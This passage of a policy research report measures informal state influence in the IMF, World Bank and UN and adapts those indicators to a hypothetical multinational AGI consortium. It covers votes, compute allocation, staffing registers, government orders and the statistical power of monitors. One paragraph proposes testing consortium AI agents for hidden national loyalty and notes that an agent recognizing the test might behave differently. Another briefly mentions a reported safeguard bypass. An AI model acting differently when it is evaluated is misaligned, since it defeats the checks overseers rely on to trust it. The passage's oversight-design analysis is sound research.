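According to the UN Chief Executives Board, Americans held 106 of the IAEA's 1,186 regular-budget professional posts at the end of 2024, or 9 per cent. They held 120 of the 378 professional posts that depended on other funds, or 32 per cent. An observer who counted only regular-budget posts would conclude that the United States was under-represented, and would miss more than half of the Americans there. The figures don't show who paid for the other 120 posts, but a researcher should look at those posts for donor influence. Across the UN system, Americans held between 7 and 8 per cent of both kinds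 of post.

The targets and the 25-agency study exclude consultants and contractors, although a consultant who drafts a policy may have more effect on it than the official who signs it. Consultants and contractors made up 78 per cent of the FAO's workforce in 2022, so nationality figures for its regular staff cover only a small part of that workforce. The Secretariat used the equivalent of 10,627 full-time non-staff workers in 2023, including 3,121 consultants and 4,125 individual contractors.

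Governments also lend staff to the UN. The Secretariat had only 92 such people in 2021, but they are a special case because they expect to return to their governments. Donors can also sponsor junior professional officers, often their own young nationals, though several now pay for candidates from poorer countries. Official statistics would list a Kenyan in a Dutch-funded post as Kenyan. To detect the donor's role in the appointment, a monitor would need to know who paid for each post and who proposed the candidate.

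Nationality also doesn't show where people trained. A Brazilian economist with an American doctorate counts as Brazilian, but may share more assumptions with American colleagues than with officials in Brasília. Chwieroth found that countries get larger IMF loans when their policymakers trained in the same tradition as the Fund's staff. An organization could have staff from every member state and still favour governments whose policymakers share the views taught at a few universities.

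### After the cuts of 2025 and 2026

The 2024 figures predate most of the recent American withdrawals and funding cuts. The UN's regular budget for 2026 removed almost 19 per cent of staff posts, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. The Secretariat had already shrunk by 1,526 people in 2024, before the American decisions of 2025, mainly because of a hiring freeze on regular posts and reductions in its peacekeeping missions in Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

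It is still unclear how the cuts have changed the mix of nationalities. American funding pays for staff from many countries, so cutting it could eliminate more jobs held by other nationals than by Americans. If agencies protect permanent staff and let temporary contracts lapse, the new mix will depend on which nationals held which kind of contract. Governments that fill the funding gap may ask for posts in return, as the results on voluntary contributions suggest.

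A state that withdraws from an organization also loses its staffing target, which is calculated from membership and contributions. WHO had recently employed 246 American professionals when the United States left in January 2026. Without a target, the statistics show no American shortfall even if every American leaves. If a state withholds money but remains a member, the shortfall stays in the statistics. Its target remains high because targets depend on what a state owes, not what it pays, while the shortage of cash prevents hiring.

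A comparison of 2024 with 2025 needs both years from the same edition of the data. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Human Resources Statistics* now extend to the end of 2025, but in October 2026 the Board rebuilt the figures for all years, removing duplicate records and contracts of less than a year. Comparing a new 2025 figure with an old 2024 one could therefore show a fall in American staff that never happened. With consistent data, researchers could compare the rates at which Americans and other staff left the same agency, at the same grade and with the same source of funding. If Americans still left faster, the change in American policy would be a more likely cause than the general shortage of money.

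## Which indicators could be adapted to an AGI consortium

In an AGI consortium, several governments would jointly fund and oversee a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. No such consortium existed in early December 2026, so there are no consortium decisions to study. Researchers can still use the voting rules and safeguards in published proposals to assess which indicators would work in one.

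### Calls for oversight and a new laboratory

Most governments that have called for international action want to supervise AI companies, not build AI together. Twenty-one national leaders and ministers and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It urges UN members to explore creating an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

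In November, France, five other countries and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a similar declaration. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* does not list the US government among the signatories. OpenAI has also supported a global body led by the United States, with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

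The closest thing to an AGI consortium is a laboratory announced on 2 December in Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission are combining public computing capacity with private investment. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than 1 billion euros, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have committed 800 million euros over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), so anyone measuring influence over the laboratory would have to track investors as well as governments.

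### A design in which the United States holds 52 per cent of the votes

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes unusually specific rules for a consortium with a dominant member. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote it, modelled the project on Intelsat, an organization that governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. He expects many of the details to be wrong, but they are precise enough to show where informal influence would matter.

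The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders a combined 15 per cent. Countries that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves would get another 10 per cent. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes.

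Most of the consortium's decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. When it gets its way on one of these, it may just have used its votes. At the IMF, it has only a sixth of the votes, which is too few to pass a loan, so its success there needs some other explanation.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. They include:

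- alignment targets, the values and limits that developers train the AI to follow (unrelated to the alignment scores that compare states)
- release of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone with a copy to run it
- deployment, the decision to put a model into use

To pass a major decision, the United States needs another 14.7 per cent of the votes and the support of at least five other founders. Any four founders can block it, even though four of average size would have only 7.5 per cent of the votes. The United States can also block it alone, since its 52 per cent is well over a third. Blocked proposals therefore provide no evidence about informal influence. The informative cases are approvals that the United States wanted and could not have secured alone.

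These conclusions depend on details of the rules. The draft treaty attached to the proposal requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but leaves out the founders' test. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes. The United States would then hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough to pass every major decision alone. If the 10 per cent set aside for other countries carried no votes either, its share would be 78 per cent. A monitor would therefore need to recalculate the formal shares before each decision, or it could mistake a change in formal power for informal influence.

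Someone also has to classify decisions as major or not. Suppose the American intelligence agencies ask to use a new model three months before its general release. Six founders must agree if the consortium treats this as deployment, but the United States can approve it alone if the consortium treats it as testing. The consortium should therefore record who classified each decision, on what grounds, and whether any member objected.

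### A partnership without the superpowers

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose a partnership of states other than the United States and China. They argue that without one, these states must either depend on foreign AI, which its home government could restrict or cut off, or limit their use of it and fall behind. They put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the EU's at 5 per cent. They think the members could afford to stay at the frontier together, though none could alone.

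One member could dominate such a partnership, although none would be as powerful as the United States. Its first large computers might include Jupiter in Germany, with 24,000 specialized chips, and Alice Recoque in France. If the main training run took place on one of them, the host government might have much more influence than its votes alone would give it.

Outside governments could also gain influence over the partnership through its computing power. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partnership might start by renting computing power, but they warn that relying on machines that are in non-member states or owned by foreign companies creates vulnerabilities that grow over time. If American companies provided 60 per cent of the computing power, the US government could delay most of the work without a seat on the board. A monitor would therefore need to track the share of computing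 power that each outside government could interrupt, as well as the behaviour of members.

### What would take the place of each indicator

The indicators used at the IMF, the World Bank and the UN have fairly close equivalents in an AGI consortium, but most of these equivalents need records that the consortium would have to keep from the start.

| Existing indicator | Equivalent in a consortium | Record needed | Benchmark |
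|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and aid | Computing time, model access, contracts | Requests, first scores, amounts granted, bids | Reviewers' ranking, equal-access rules, shares of contributions |
| General Assembly votes | Members' positions on major decisions | Written positions submitted before talks | The outcome those positions would produce under the voting rules |
| Staff nationality | Credentials, clearances, emergency powers | Register of who can do what, and which government can stop them | Powers that the treaty gives each member |
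| Approval and payment dates | Days to approve access, evaluations and deployment | Date and time of every stage | Deadlines and the time comparable cases took |

### Computing time and model access

As with loans, members would ask for more computing time than the consortium could provide. Reviewers could score each proposal without knowing which country it came from, and any project scoring at least 70 out of 100 would get time. A monitor could then check which projects got time despite scoring below 70. Suppose 20 proposals with American backing and 20 others score between 60 and 69. If 12 of the first group get time but only four of the second, managers are making exceptions three times as often for American-backed projects.

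This benchmark is better than most available for IMF loans, because nobody has to estimate from economic data how much each applicant needed. It resembles Lang's comparison between the debt rating a formula produced and the rating a country received. But pressure could also affect the scores themselves. The World Bank's *Doing Business* rankings showed that a published result can look normal when the drafts do not, so the consortium should keep each reviewer's first score and a record of every change.

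Total computing time can also mislead. Training a large model requires thousands of chips working together. A member that gets 10,000 chips for one day and a member that gets 100 chips for 100 days have the same number of chip-days, but only the first could attempt a large training run. The record should therefore include how many chips each project used at once.

Access to models is easier to judge. The consortium could require every founder's designated agency to receive the same version on the same day, with the same limits on use. Departures from this rule could then be identified without a regression. The record has to be detailed, because two members may both have access while one uses a newer version, or a version without the safeguards that stop it from helping with cyberattacks. The record would also need to include a reason for each difference.

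Access is the best replacement for loans as an indicator, provided the consortium adopts a rule that sets how much each member gets. Without that rule, a monitor would have to work out how much access each member ought to have, and members with advanced cyber agencies could reasonably argue for more. Computing time is a good second choice because a monitor could compare allocations with reviewers' scores.

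### Contracts and the return coefficient

The European Space Agency (ESA) already publishes a simple measure of who gets contracts. Its convention aims to return each member's contributions to that country's companies as contracts, and it tracks this with a return coefficient:

return coefficient = share of contracts / share of contributions

A coefficient of 1 means that the share of contracts won by a country's companies equals the country's share of contributions. If American companies won 70 per cent of an AGI consortium's contracts and the United States contributed 52 per cent of the money, in line with its equity, the US coefficient would be 0.70/0.52, or 1.35. The other members together would receive 30 per cent of the contracts for 48 per cent of the money, a coefficient of 0.63.

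But the 52 per cent is the United States' share of the equity, which may differ from its share of the money. Forethought's design gives 10 per cent of the equity to countries that stay out of the race. If they pay nothing for it, the United States contributes 52/90 of the money, or 57.8 per cent, and its coefficient falls to 1.21.

A country's share of contracts could also be compared with its share of the capacity to do the work. If the United States has 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and receives 70 per cent of the contracts, it receives slightly less than its share (70/75 = 0.93). As with the over-representation ratio for staff, whether a country appears to have too many or too few contracts depends on the benchmark.

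A raw total also counts a contract to build a warehouse the same as a contract to train the model. ESA's convention avoids this by weighting contracts according to their technological interest. Suppose the consortium spends 60 million dollars on research and 40 million on buildings and power, and American companies win all the research contracts and 10 million of the rest. If spending on buildings and power is given half the weight, the American share is (60 + 5)/(60 + 20), or 81 per cent, and the coefficient rises from 1.35 to 1.56.

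The measure suits ESA because the agency buys many different things from many companies, so managers can correct an imbalance in later contracts. An AGI consortium might instead hire one main developer. If the best candidate were American, the US coefficient would be far above 1 even without favouritism, and forcing it back to 1 could mean hiring a weaker developer. If the rules required a coefficient near 1, a result near 1 would show only that managers had followed the rules.

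The return coefficient is therefore useful for deciding where to look but poor evidence of influence. The bids would be more informative, because a monitor could check how often the bid with the highest technical score lost and whether the winner usually came from the dominant member. The choice of the main developer deserves particular attention, since the draft treaty makes it a major decision that the United States could not normally take alone.

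### Positions recorded before bargaining

General Assembly votes would be a poor measure of alignment within the consortium. The nine founders are all close partners of the United States, so their voting scores would differ much less than those of the IMF's borrowers. A government's votes on the Middle East or nuclear weapons are also weak evidence of how long it wants to test an AI model. The consortium's own board, like the IMF's, might rarely vote.

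Each member could submit a sealed written position on each major decision before discussions begin. Inspectors would open the positions after the decision and compare them with the outcome.

Suppose the founders must decide how long to test a finished model before deploying it. The United States would accept two weeks. The other eight want at least 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16 and 20 weeks. If everybody stuck to these positions, six founders would accept a proposal only if it allowed at least ten weeks of testing. If the board approves deployment after four weeks, at least three founders must have accepted less testing than they originally wanted.

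This shows changes in position that the final vote would not, but it does not explain them. The three founders may have seen reassuring test results, obtained something in return or given in to a threat. The record should therefore include any new evidence that arrived during the talks. A monitor could also check whether the members that moved furthest relied most on American computing power or had an access request pending. If dependent members moved towards the United States and equally well-informed independent ones did not, pressure would become a more likely explanation.

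The positions could also reveal influence by smaller members, which a monitor who tested only for American influence would miss. Forethought suggests that countries essential to making advanced chips could threaten to withhold equipment to bring the United States into the project. The Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the machines that print those chips, could use the same threat to influence the board even if it held perhaps 2 per cent of the votes.

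Recorded positions would probably be the most useful indicator for major decisions. They are hard to introduce later, because a dominant member that is already getting what it wants would have little reason to agree. Governments might exaggerate their opening demands, so their recorded positions need to be checked against earlier statements and technical advice.

### Credentials, clearances and emergency powers

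A monitor could count Americans on the consortium's staff, as researchers do at the UN, but control would depend more on who could copy the weights, change the training instructions, approve a release or shut down a data centre. The over-representation ratio still works if it counts these powers instead of posts. For example, if the treaty entitles each founder to one of nine emergency shutdown officers and Americans hold three of the positions, the US ratio is 3.

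Nationality alone may still misstate a government's influence. Forethought's design would encrypt the weights and, if technically feasible, divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without six founders' agreement. If each founder appointed one of its own nationals to look after its part, the United States would appear to control one part of nine. But if four other founders stored their parts with American cloud companies that American courts can compel to cooperate, the US government could reach five parts, one short of the six it needs. The register should therefore record which governments can legally compel or block each person and company, as well as each person's nationality.

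Security clearances are another way to influence staffing. If one government vets everyone who works with the weights, it can exclude candidates without taking part in their appointment. The consortium should record how many people of each nationality apply for clearance, how many fail and how long each decision takes. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information with the United States, so their nationals might get clearance faster for that reason alone. It would be fairer to compare the four other founders with each other, or the same country's applicants before and after a dispute with Washington.

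Headcounts will mean less as AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, do more of the research. Suppose 40 per cent of the human staff are American, but agents do 80 per cent of the work. If Americans lead the teams that direct 90 per cent of the agents' work, the share of research done or directed by Americans is

(0.2 × 0.4) + (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.80

or 80 per cent, twice what the headcount suggests. The calculation treats all work as equally important, which it won't be, but it shows why the register has to include who can instruct the agents, how much computing time each agent can use and who reviews its results.

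The agents could also be biased without being instructed to be. Under the draft treaty, the consortium's alignment targets would prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. If agents help to score applications for computing time, inspectors could check for such loyalty by submitting the same application many times and changing only the applicant's country, which is impossible with human officials. If the American version averaged 74 and the Dutch version 68, that would be direct evidence of bias. The applications would have to look real, because an agent that recognized the test might behave differently.

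A headcount of the consortium's employees would be one of the weaker indicators. A register of powers would be much stronger, provided inspectors could check it against the computer systems themselves, not just an organization chart.

### Days to approve access, evaluations and deployment

Delay could be more harmful in a consortium than at the World Bank, because models go out of date quickly. Abecassis and colleagues estimated in 2025 that freely downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on some tasks and more than six months overall. A member that gets access 90 days late might therefore have little advantage over a country that never joined.

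The systems that grant access could automatically record the time of each stage. A monitor could then separate delays inside the consortium from delays in a member's own agency, as researchers could with World Bank projects. The monitor could also check whether any security questions were necessary.

An AGI consortium might favour a powerful member by shortening the evaluation of its models. If independent testers usually get 30 days with a new model but only ten when the United States wants to deploy it quickly, the consortium has relaxed its standards even if every test result is accurate. The benchmark could be a minimum testing period for each level of risk, with reasons given for every exception. Without a fixed minimum, testing times would be hard to compare, because a more capable model may need different tests.

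Deployment dates alone are the least useful of the three, because there would be few of them and each would depend on technical problems as well as politics. They become more informative when read alongside the members' recorded positions and the evaluators' first recommendation.

The proposal also contains an equivalent of an IMF suspension. Countries need the consortium's permission to train models above a certain size. Those that train without it can lose their good standing, which would cut them off from AI-related trade. A monitor could measure the days from an apparent violation to a ruling, and compare the delays for countries close to the United States with those for other countries in similar cases. As with suspended IMF loans, the most informative cases would be violations by American allies, including any that never led to a ruling.

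### Orders from the host state

All these records could look normal even if a government controlled the project through its contractor. For example, if an American company develops the AGI, its managers have to obey American law as well as the consortium's board.

An order to Anthropic in June 2026 shows how this could work. The US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the ban applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company shut off the models for all customers to ensure compliance. Access returned on 1 July.

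The Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that European users had lost access because of a domestic American decision, which they had no say in and could not appeal. The Netherlands would be a founding member in Forethought's design, but without a rule about such orders from the host government, its seat on the board might not have helped. If six founders voted to deploy a model, the board's records would show a successful vote even if the host government then told the contractor to withhold the model from everyone but Americans.

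An order like this uses formal powers under American law, but it counts as informal influence over the consortium because the treaty gives the United States no such power. It could also affect staffing without changing the headcount. If the contractor employed 300 researchers, 120 of them foreign, all 300 would stay on the payroll, but the order would bar the 120 foreign researchers from using the model they were building.

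The government may have had a good reason for the order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* relays Anthropic's account that officials were worried about a way of bypassing the safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The order restricted only foreigners, although an American could also exploit a weak safeguard. This may be because the government used export controls, which are designed to limit what foreigners receive. Inside a consortium, the benchmark for such an order would be what the consortium's own safety rules required for the same problem. If independent evaluators also recommended a suspension, the host state's order would be weak evidence of self-interest.

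The consortium could make such a comparison only if it knew what the order required. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the US government had not published the order, so outsiders depended largely on the company's description of it. The consortium's contract should therefore require the developer to log every government order that affects the models, staff, weights or computers. Each entry would give the agency, time, legal basis, instruction, company's response and date the restriction ended.

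The log also has to cover requests. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations vetted by the federal government. It acted under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). A log limited to legally binding orders would not have included this. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that the administration reportedly finalized a voluntary framework for advanced models in August but did not publish it. Developers might adjust their plans to such a framework without a separate request for each model.

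Host-state law might forbid a contractor to disclose some orders. The treaty could require the host to let inspectors from other founders read these orders in secret, though the host might refuse in an emergency. Inspectors could partly make up for this by comparing every change in access with the board's decisions. Suppose the systems record 200 changes in a year, and 12 of them don't follow from a decision by the board or its staff. If nine of those 12 reduced access for non-Americans, inspectors would have reason to question the contractor, even if the log contained no orders. The comparison would also catch changes that the contractor made because it expected the government to want them.

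The safeguards in Forethought's design would limit the host's power but not remove it. All founders could shut down the data centres, which would help if the United States tried to take over the project but not if it withheld a model from the others. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and any six of the other eight founders could agree to decrypt the weights. They could then, in principle, run the model without American consent, but they might still need the contractor's engineers and software, which could be subject to American orders.

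The log of government orders and requests should be among the first records that members insist on. A single entry could show that a government had overridden a board decision, and the log doesn't require an estimate of what the consortium would otherwise have done. A partnership without the United States would also need such a log, covering its foreign suppliers of chips and computing power as well as the members that hosted its machines.

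## How many decisions a monitor needs before it can detect favouritism

A consortium could keep every record it needs and still make too few decisions for a statistical test to detect favouritism. Studies of loans and aid often use thousands of observations, whereas a consortium might have ten members and make a few dozen decisions a year. Having few decisions reduces a test's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. When power is low, failing to detect favouritism is only weak evidence that there is none.

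### Four years to detect a 20-point advantage

Suppose members send the consortium 40 requests for computing time a year, and the dominant member backs half of them. The two kinds of request are equally good, but managers approve 80 per cent of the backed ones and 60 per cent of the others. The number of each kind that a monitor needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

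where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power. Here n is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24)/0.04, or about 80. With 20 requests of each kind a year, the monitor has to wait four years.

After one year the power is only about 28 per cent, so the test would miss the favouritism nearly three times out of four. The monitor would expect 16 approvals among the backed requests and 12 among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. To be statistically significant, the difference would have to be about six requests, or 30 percentage points, so a significant result in the first year would overstate the advantage by at least half. If the dominant member backed only ten of the 40 requests, the wait would be nearly five years.

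These figures treat requests as independent, but requests from the same member tend to have similar results. Suppose ten members send 16 requests each over four years, and the dominant member always backs the same five members. If a tenth of the variation in results comes from lasting differences between members, statisticians divide the number of requests by 1 + (16 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.5, so the 160 requests count as only 64 independent ones. Waiting longer cannot solve this, because requests from ten members can never count as more than 100 independent ones (10/0.1), and the test needs about 160. The problem shrinks if the dominant member backs only some of each member's requests, because the monitor can then compare the backed and unbacked requests of the same member.

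### Measuring speed instead of approval

Now suppose managers approve both kinds of request equally often but take 30 per cent less time over the backed ones. A few requests always take very long, so the monitor would use the logarithm of handling time. A 30 per cent saving lowers the logarithm by 0.357. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5, about two-thirds of requests take between 0.6 and 1.65 times as long as a typical one. The formula becomes

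n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² / 0.357²

which gives about 31 of each kind. That would take about 19 months instead of four years.

A 30 per cent saving in time and a 20-point gain in approvals are different favours, so the comparison is a little unfair. If the saving were only 15 per cent, the monitor would need about 149 requests of each kind. But an approval shows only yes or no, so a narrow approval looks the same as an easy one. Where possible, a monitor should therefore use more detailed measurements, such as the share of the requested computing time that each project received.

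A monitor also needs fewer decisions when it has good benchmarks. If a request's complexity and its reviewers' scores explained half the variation in handling time, about 16 requests of each kind would be enough, half as many as without those records.

Some decisions are too rare for any such test. If the consortium made six major decisions a year, collecting 160 would take almost 27 years. The monitor would instead have to study each decision separately, comparing the outcome with the positions members recorded beforehand.

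### Five indicators, twenty chances of a false alarm

A monitor could try to make up for low statistical power by watching more indicators, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Checking five indicators every quarter means 20 tests a year. If there is no favouritism, and the tests are independent with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate each, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If each quarterly test also reuses data from earlier in the year, the results are correlated and the chance falls to about 49 per cent, which is still far too high for an alarm to be strong evidence of favouritism.

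The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests a year, each has a threshold of 0.25 per cent, and the chance of any false alarm in a year is just under 5 per cent. But the stricter threshold nearly doubles the number of decisions required. A monitor could instead choose one main indicator, test it once a year and use the others only to decide where to look.

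Corrections for multiple testing work only if the monitor counts every test. If the monitor decides after seeing the results which requests count as "backed", or which unusual cases to leave out, it is in effect running many tests and reporting one. The monitor should therefore write down the indicators, definitions, benchmarks and test dates before the data arrive. This also protects the dominant member from a monitor determined to find favouritism.

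Since 2003, the IMF has required loans above its normal limits to meet criteria fixed in advance, which now cover the borrower's need, its debt, its access to markets and the programme's chances of success. But the Fund changed the policy in 2009, 2010 and 2016, and the 2010 change came in the same year as its first loan to Greece in the euro crisis. If a consortium changed its criteria, the monitor should judge each request by the version in force when the request arrived.

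### Alarms that open an inquiry

An alarm does not prove favouritism, even when the monitor is well designed. Suppose favouritism is real in two of the 20 tests, and each of those two tests has a 30 per cent chance of detecting it. The monitor can expect 0.6 true alarms a year (2 × 0.3) and 0.9 false ones (18 × 0.05), so most alarms would be false.

A false alarm does limited harm if it only leads inspectors to read the files and interview the people involved. The monitor can then accept more false alarms in return for an earlier warning. The table shows how long it would take to detect favouritism in the two invented examples at 80 per cent power.

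| Chance of a false alarm in each test | Approval: requests of each kind | Approval: years | Speed: requests of each kind | Speed: years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (Bonferroni, 20 tests) | 150 | 7.5 | 59 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 80 | 4.0 | 31 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 45 | 2.3 | 18 | 0.9 |

With one test a year at the 20 per cent threshold, inspectors would open a needless inquiry about once every five years. That seems reasonable in exchange for halving the wait.

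The IMF's own evaluators already work mainly by inquiry when cases are few. Its Independent Evaluation Office used country case studies, board records and interviews to examine 38 loans above the normal limits that began and ended between 2002 and 2023. These were only a third of the Fund's ordinary loans by number but about 80 per cent by value. According to *IEO Releases Evaluation of The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (2024), the evaluators found that the way the Fund applied its criteria created a perception of uneven treatment, and that some staff assessments seemed too optimistic.

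One of the loans went to Argentina in 2018. In a commentary for the Bretton Woods Committee, Frank Vogl writes that many Argentines believed the Fund was trying to help President Mauricio Macri politically. The evaluators recommended clearer criteria without having to establish whether any government had asked for this, and the board supported all their recommendations. An inquiry can therefore lead to better rules even when it can't identify who applied pressure.

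### How a watched member could adapt

A member that knows which indicators the monitor uses can try to look fair on them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects a similar problem with treaties that relax their limits once certain conditions are met, because companies with money at stake would work hard to meet the conditions regardless of their purpose.

In the example of computing time, the dominant member could lower its own success rate by backing requests it expects to fail. If it backs 60 serious requests and managers approve 80 per cent of them, 48 succeed. If it also backs 20 hopeless requests and they all fail, its rate drops to 48 out of 80, or 60 per cent, the same as everybody else's. A monitor could detect this from reviewers' scores, because the hopeless requests would have low scores and the serious ones would still succeed more often than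 their scores justified.

Favouritism would be harder to detect if the dominant member hid some of its support. Suppose it backs half the requests but openly backs only half of those. The monitor would count the rest as ordinary requests, whose approval rate would rise from 60 to 67 per cent. The measured advantage would shrink from 20 points to 13, and the monitor would need more than ten years to detect it. Managers should therefore have to record every contact about a request, including telephone calls.

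The member could also move its favours to something nobody measures, such as early news of test results or help from the consortium's best engineers. The bodies governing UN organizations already have limited sight of the conditions that agency heads accept in return for voluntary funds, according to the UN Joint Inspection Unit's *Report of the Joint Inspection Unit for 2025* (2026).

Random checks can partly cover the decisions that no indicator tracks. Suppose managers make 200 such smaller decisions a year, and ten of them are favours. If inspectors pick 20 of the 200 at random, they have about a two-in-three chance of picking at least one favour, although they would still have to recognize it. The monitor could also give several members a sealed list of extra indicators, to be opened at the end of the year. The dominant member could not prepare for these indicators, and the monitor could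 not choose them to suit the results.

A government can use a similar evasion in staffing by placing friendly nationals of other countries instead of its own. With perhaps ten senior appointments a year, a statistical test would be almost useless. A more practical rule would make every candidate disclose who proposed them, who will pay them and whether a government has promised them a later job.

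### Records that are missing or late

Inquiries depend on documents that the people under scrutiny often control. In 2016 the IMF Independent Evaluation Office reported on the Fund's loans to Greece, Ireland and Portugal during the euro crisis. Staff had prepared many documents outside the normal channels, and sometimes kept them in personal files. Nobody could find written records on some sensitive matters. The evaluators received other papers only after the managing director intervened, when a draft of their report was already circulating. In some instances they could not work out who had made a decision. Outsiders using published data have little chance of doing so if trained evaluators inside the institution could not.

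The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's current rules, set out in *Evaluation Policy of the Independent Evaluation Office* (2025), require staff to accept requests for interviews and, with few exceptions, hand over documents. One exception is a "zone of privacy" for confidential communications between the Fund's top managers and outsiders, which would probably cover Rubin's 1995 call to Camdessus. The office can also be shut out of board meetings with restricted attendance, like the one where directors discussed Mexico's loan.

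There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A head who could never speak privately to a finance minister might handle a crisis worse. In an AGI consortium, detailed records could help a thief find the model's weights. But inspectors rarely need to know how a model works to see who got access to it and when, so the consortium could give them the names, times and decisions while keeping technical details separate. If inspectors need security clearances, no single government should be able to veto them all.

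Delay is a further problem, because the IMF office's evaluations have usually taken about 23 months and its rules require it to avoid interfering with current programmes. *The IEO among its Peers*, from the office's own history, traces that rule to directors' worries about sensitive loan negotiations. When the office prepared its study of the euro crisis, several directors and senior officials argued that it could not examine even Greece's cancelled 2010 loan, because a later one was still running. The office went ahead without knowing how much cooperation to expect.

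*Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability* (García-Silva, Sembene and Jin, 2024), an outside panel's report, urged the office to begin some evaluations earlier, and the office has since agreed. It now aims for about 18 months, or 12 for narrow topics. Even that would be too slow for a consortium whose models might be out of date within a few months. The consortium's monitor would need records as decisions happened, and a rule that barred it from changing a decision under review but not from looking at it.

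### Who should run the monitor

The people responsible for a decision should not choose who assesses it. *Institutional design and biases in evaluation reports by international organizations*, by Eckhard, Jankauskas and Leuschner, covers 1,082 evaluation reports from nine UN organizations. They used a language model to classify nearly a million sentences as positive, negative or neutral. For each report's executive summary, they calculated the share of non-neutral sentences that were positive. This share was about 9 percentage points higher when the unit responsible for the work had commissioned the evaluation than when a central evaluation office had.

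Part of that gap may reflect easier projects, since it fell to about 5 points when the analysis controlled for the type of activity and the organization's general performance. But that analysis also compared reports across organizations, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The gap was also smaller in the main text than in the summaries, which are the part busy officials read.

Control of the evaluation office's budget, staff and agenda made no clear difference to how positive the findings were, although Eckhard and Jankauskas (2020) had argued in *Explaining the political use of evaluation in international organizations* that evaluators lean towards whoever controls their budget. The project's final report, *Abschlussbericht für DFG Projekt "A 'gold standard' of institutional assessment?"*, may reconcile these results. In a sample of 240 reports, offices under management's control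 tended to recommend more resources and avoid proposing more oversight, while those under member states' control concentrated on accountability. Pressure may therefore affect what evaluators propose more than what they find.

The IMF's board appoints the head of its evaluation office for a single six-year term. The head cannot join the Fund's regular staff afterward, which removes the temptation to please a future employer. But the board can dismiss the head at any time, approves the office's budget and makes the final decision on disputed documents. In the *Statement by the Managing Director on the Fourth External Evaluation*, the managing director wanted the evaluators to stay at arm's length from the board because it approves all the lending they examine.

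Outside panels have reviewed the IMF's evaluation office four times. The first panel thought the board and management might have undue influence over it, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Independence of IMF's evaluation arm questioned* (2006). By 2024, García-Silva and colleagues considered the office's independence well established, though they noted that successive panels had found too little follow-up on its recommendations. Formal independence reduces the risk of undue influence but does not remove it. World Bank evaluators have similar protections, yet Kilby and Michaelowa found that they gave better ratings to countries on the Security Council.

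Copying the IMF's rules would be risky in Forethought's design, where the United States has 52 per cent of the votes. If dismissing the monitor were an ordinary decision, the United States could do it alone. But treating everything as a major decision would let the United States block a new budget or a request for documents. The monitor's work should instead continue unless a broad majority stops it. The budget would renew automatically, and inspectors would receive any document unless holders of two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders agreed to withhold it.

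The UN Joint Inspection Unit is another possible model for spreading control. According to its *Strengthening Oversight Through Member State Engagement*, member states nominate the unit's eleven inspectors and the General Assembly elects them for five years to serve in a personal capacity, so no agency head chooses them. But the unit covers 28 organizations and issued only six reports in 2025, one of them a management review of a single organization. At that rate, each organization would get such a review once in 28 years, so a consortium would need permanent inspectors of its own.

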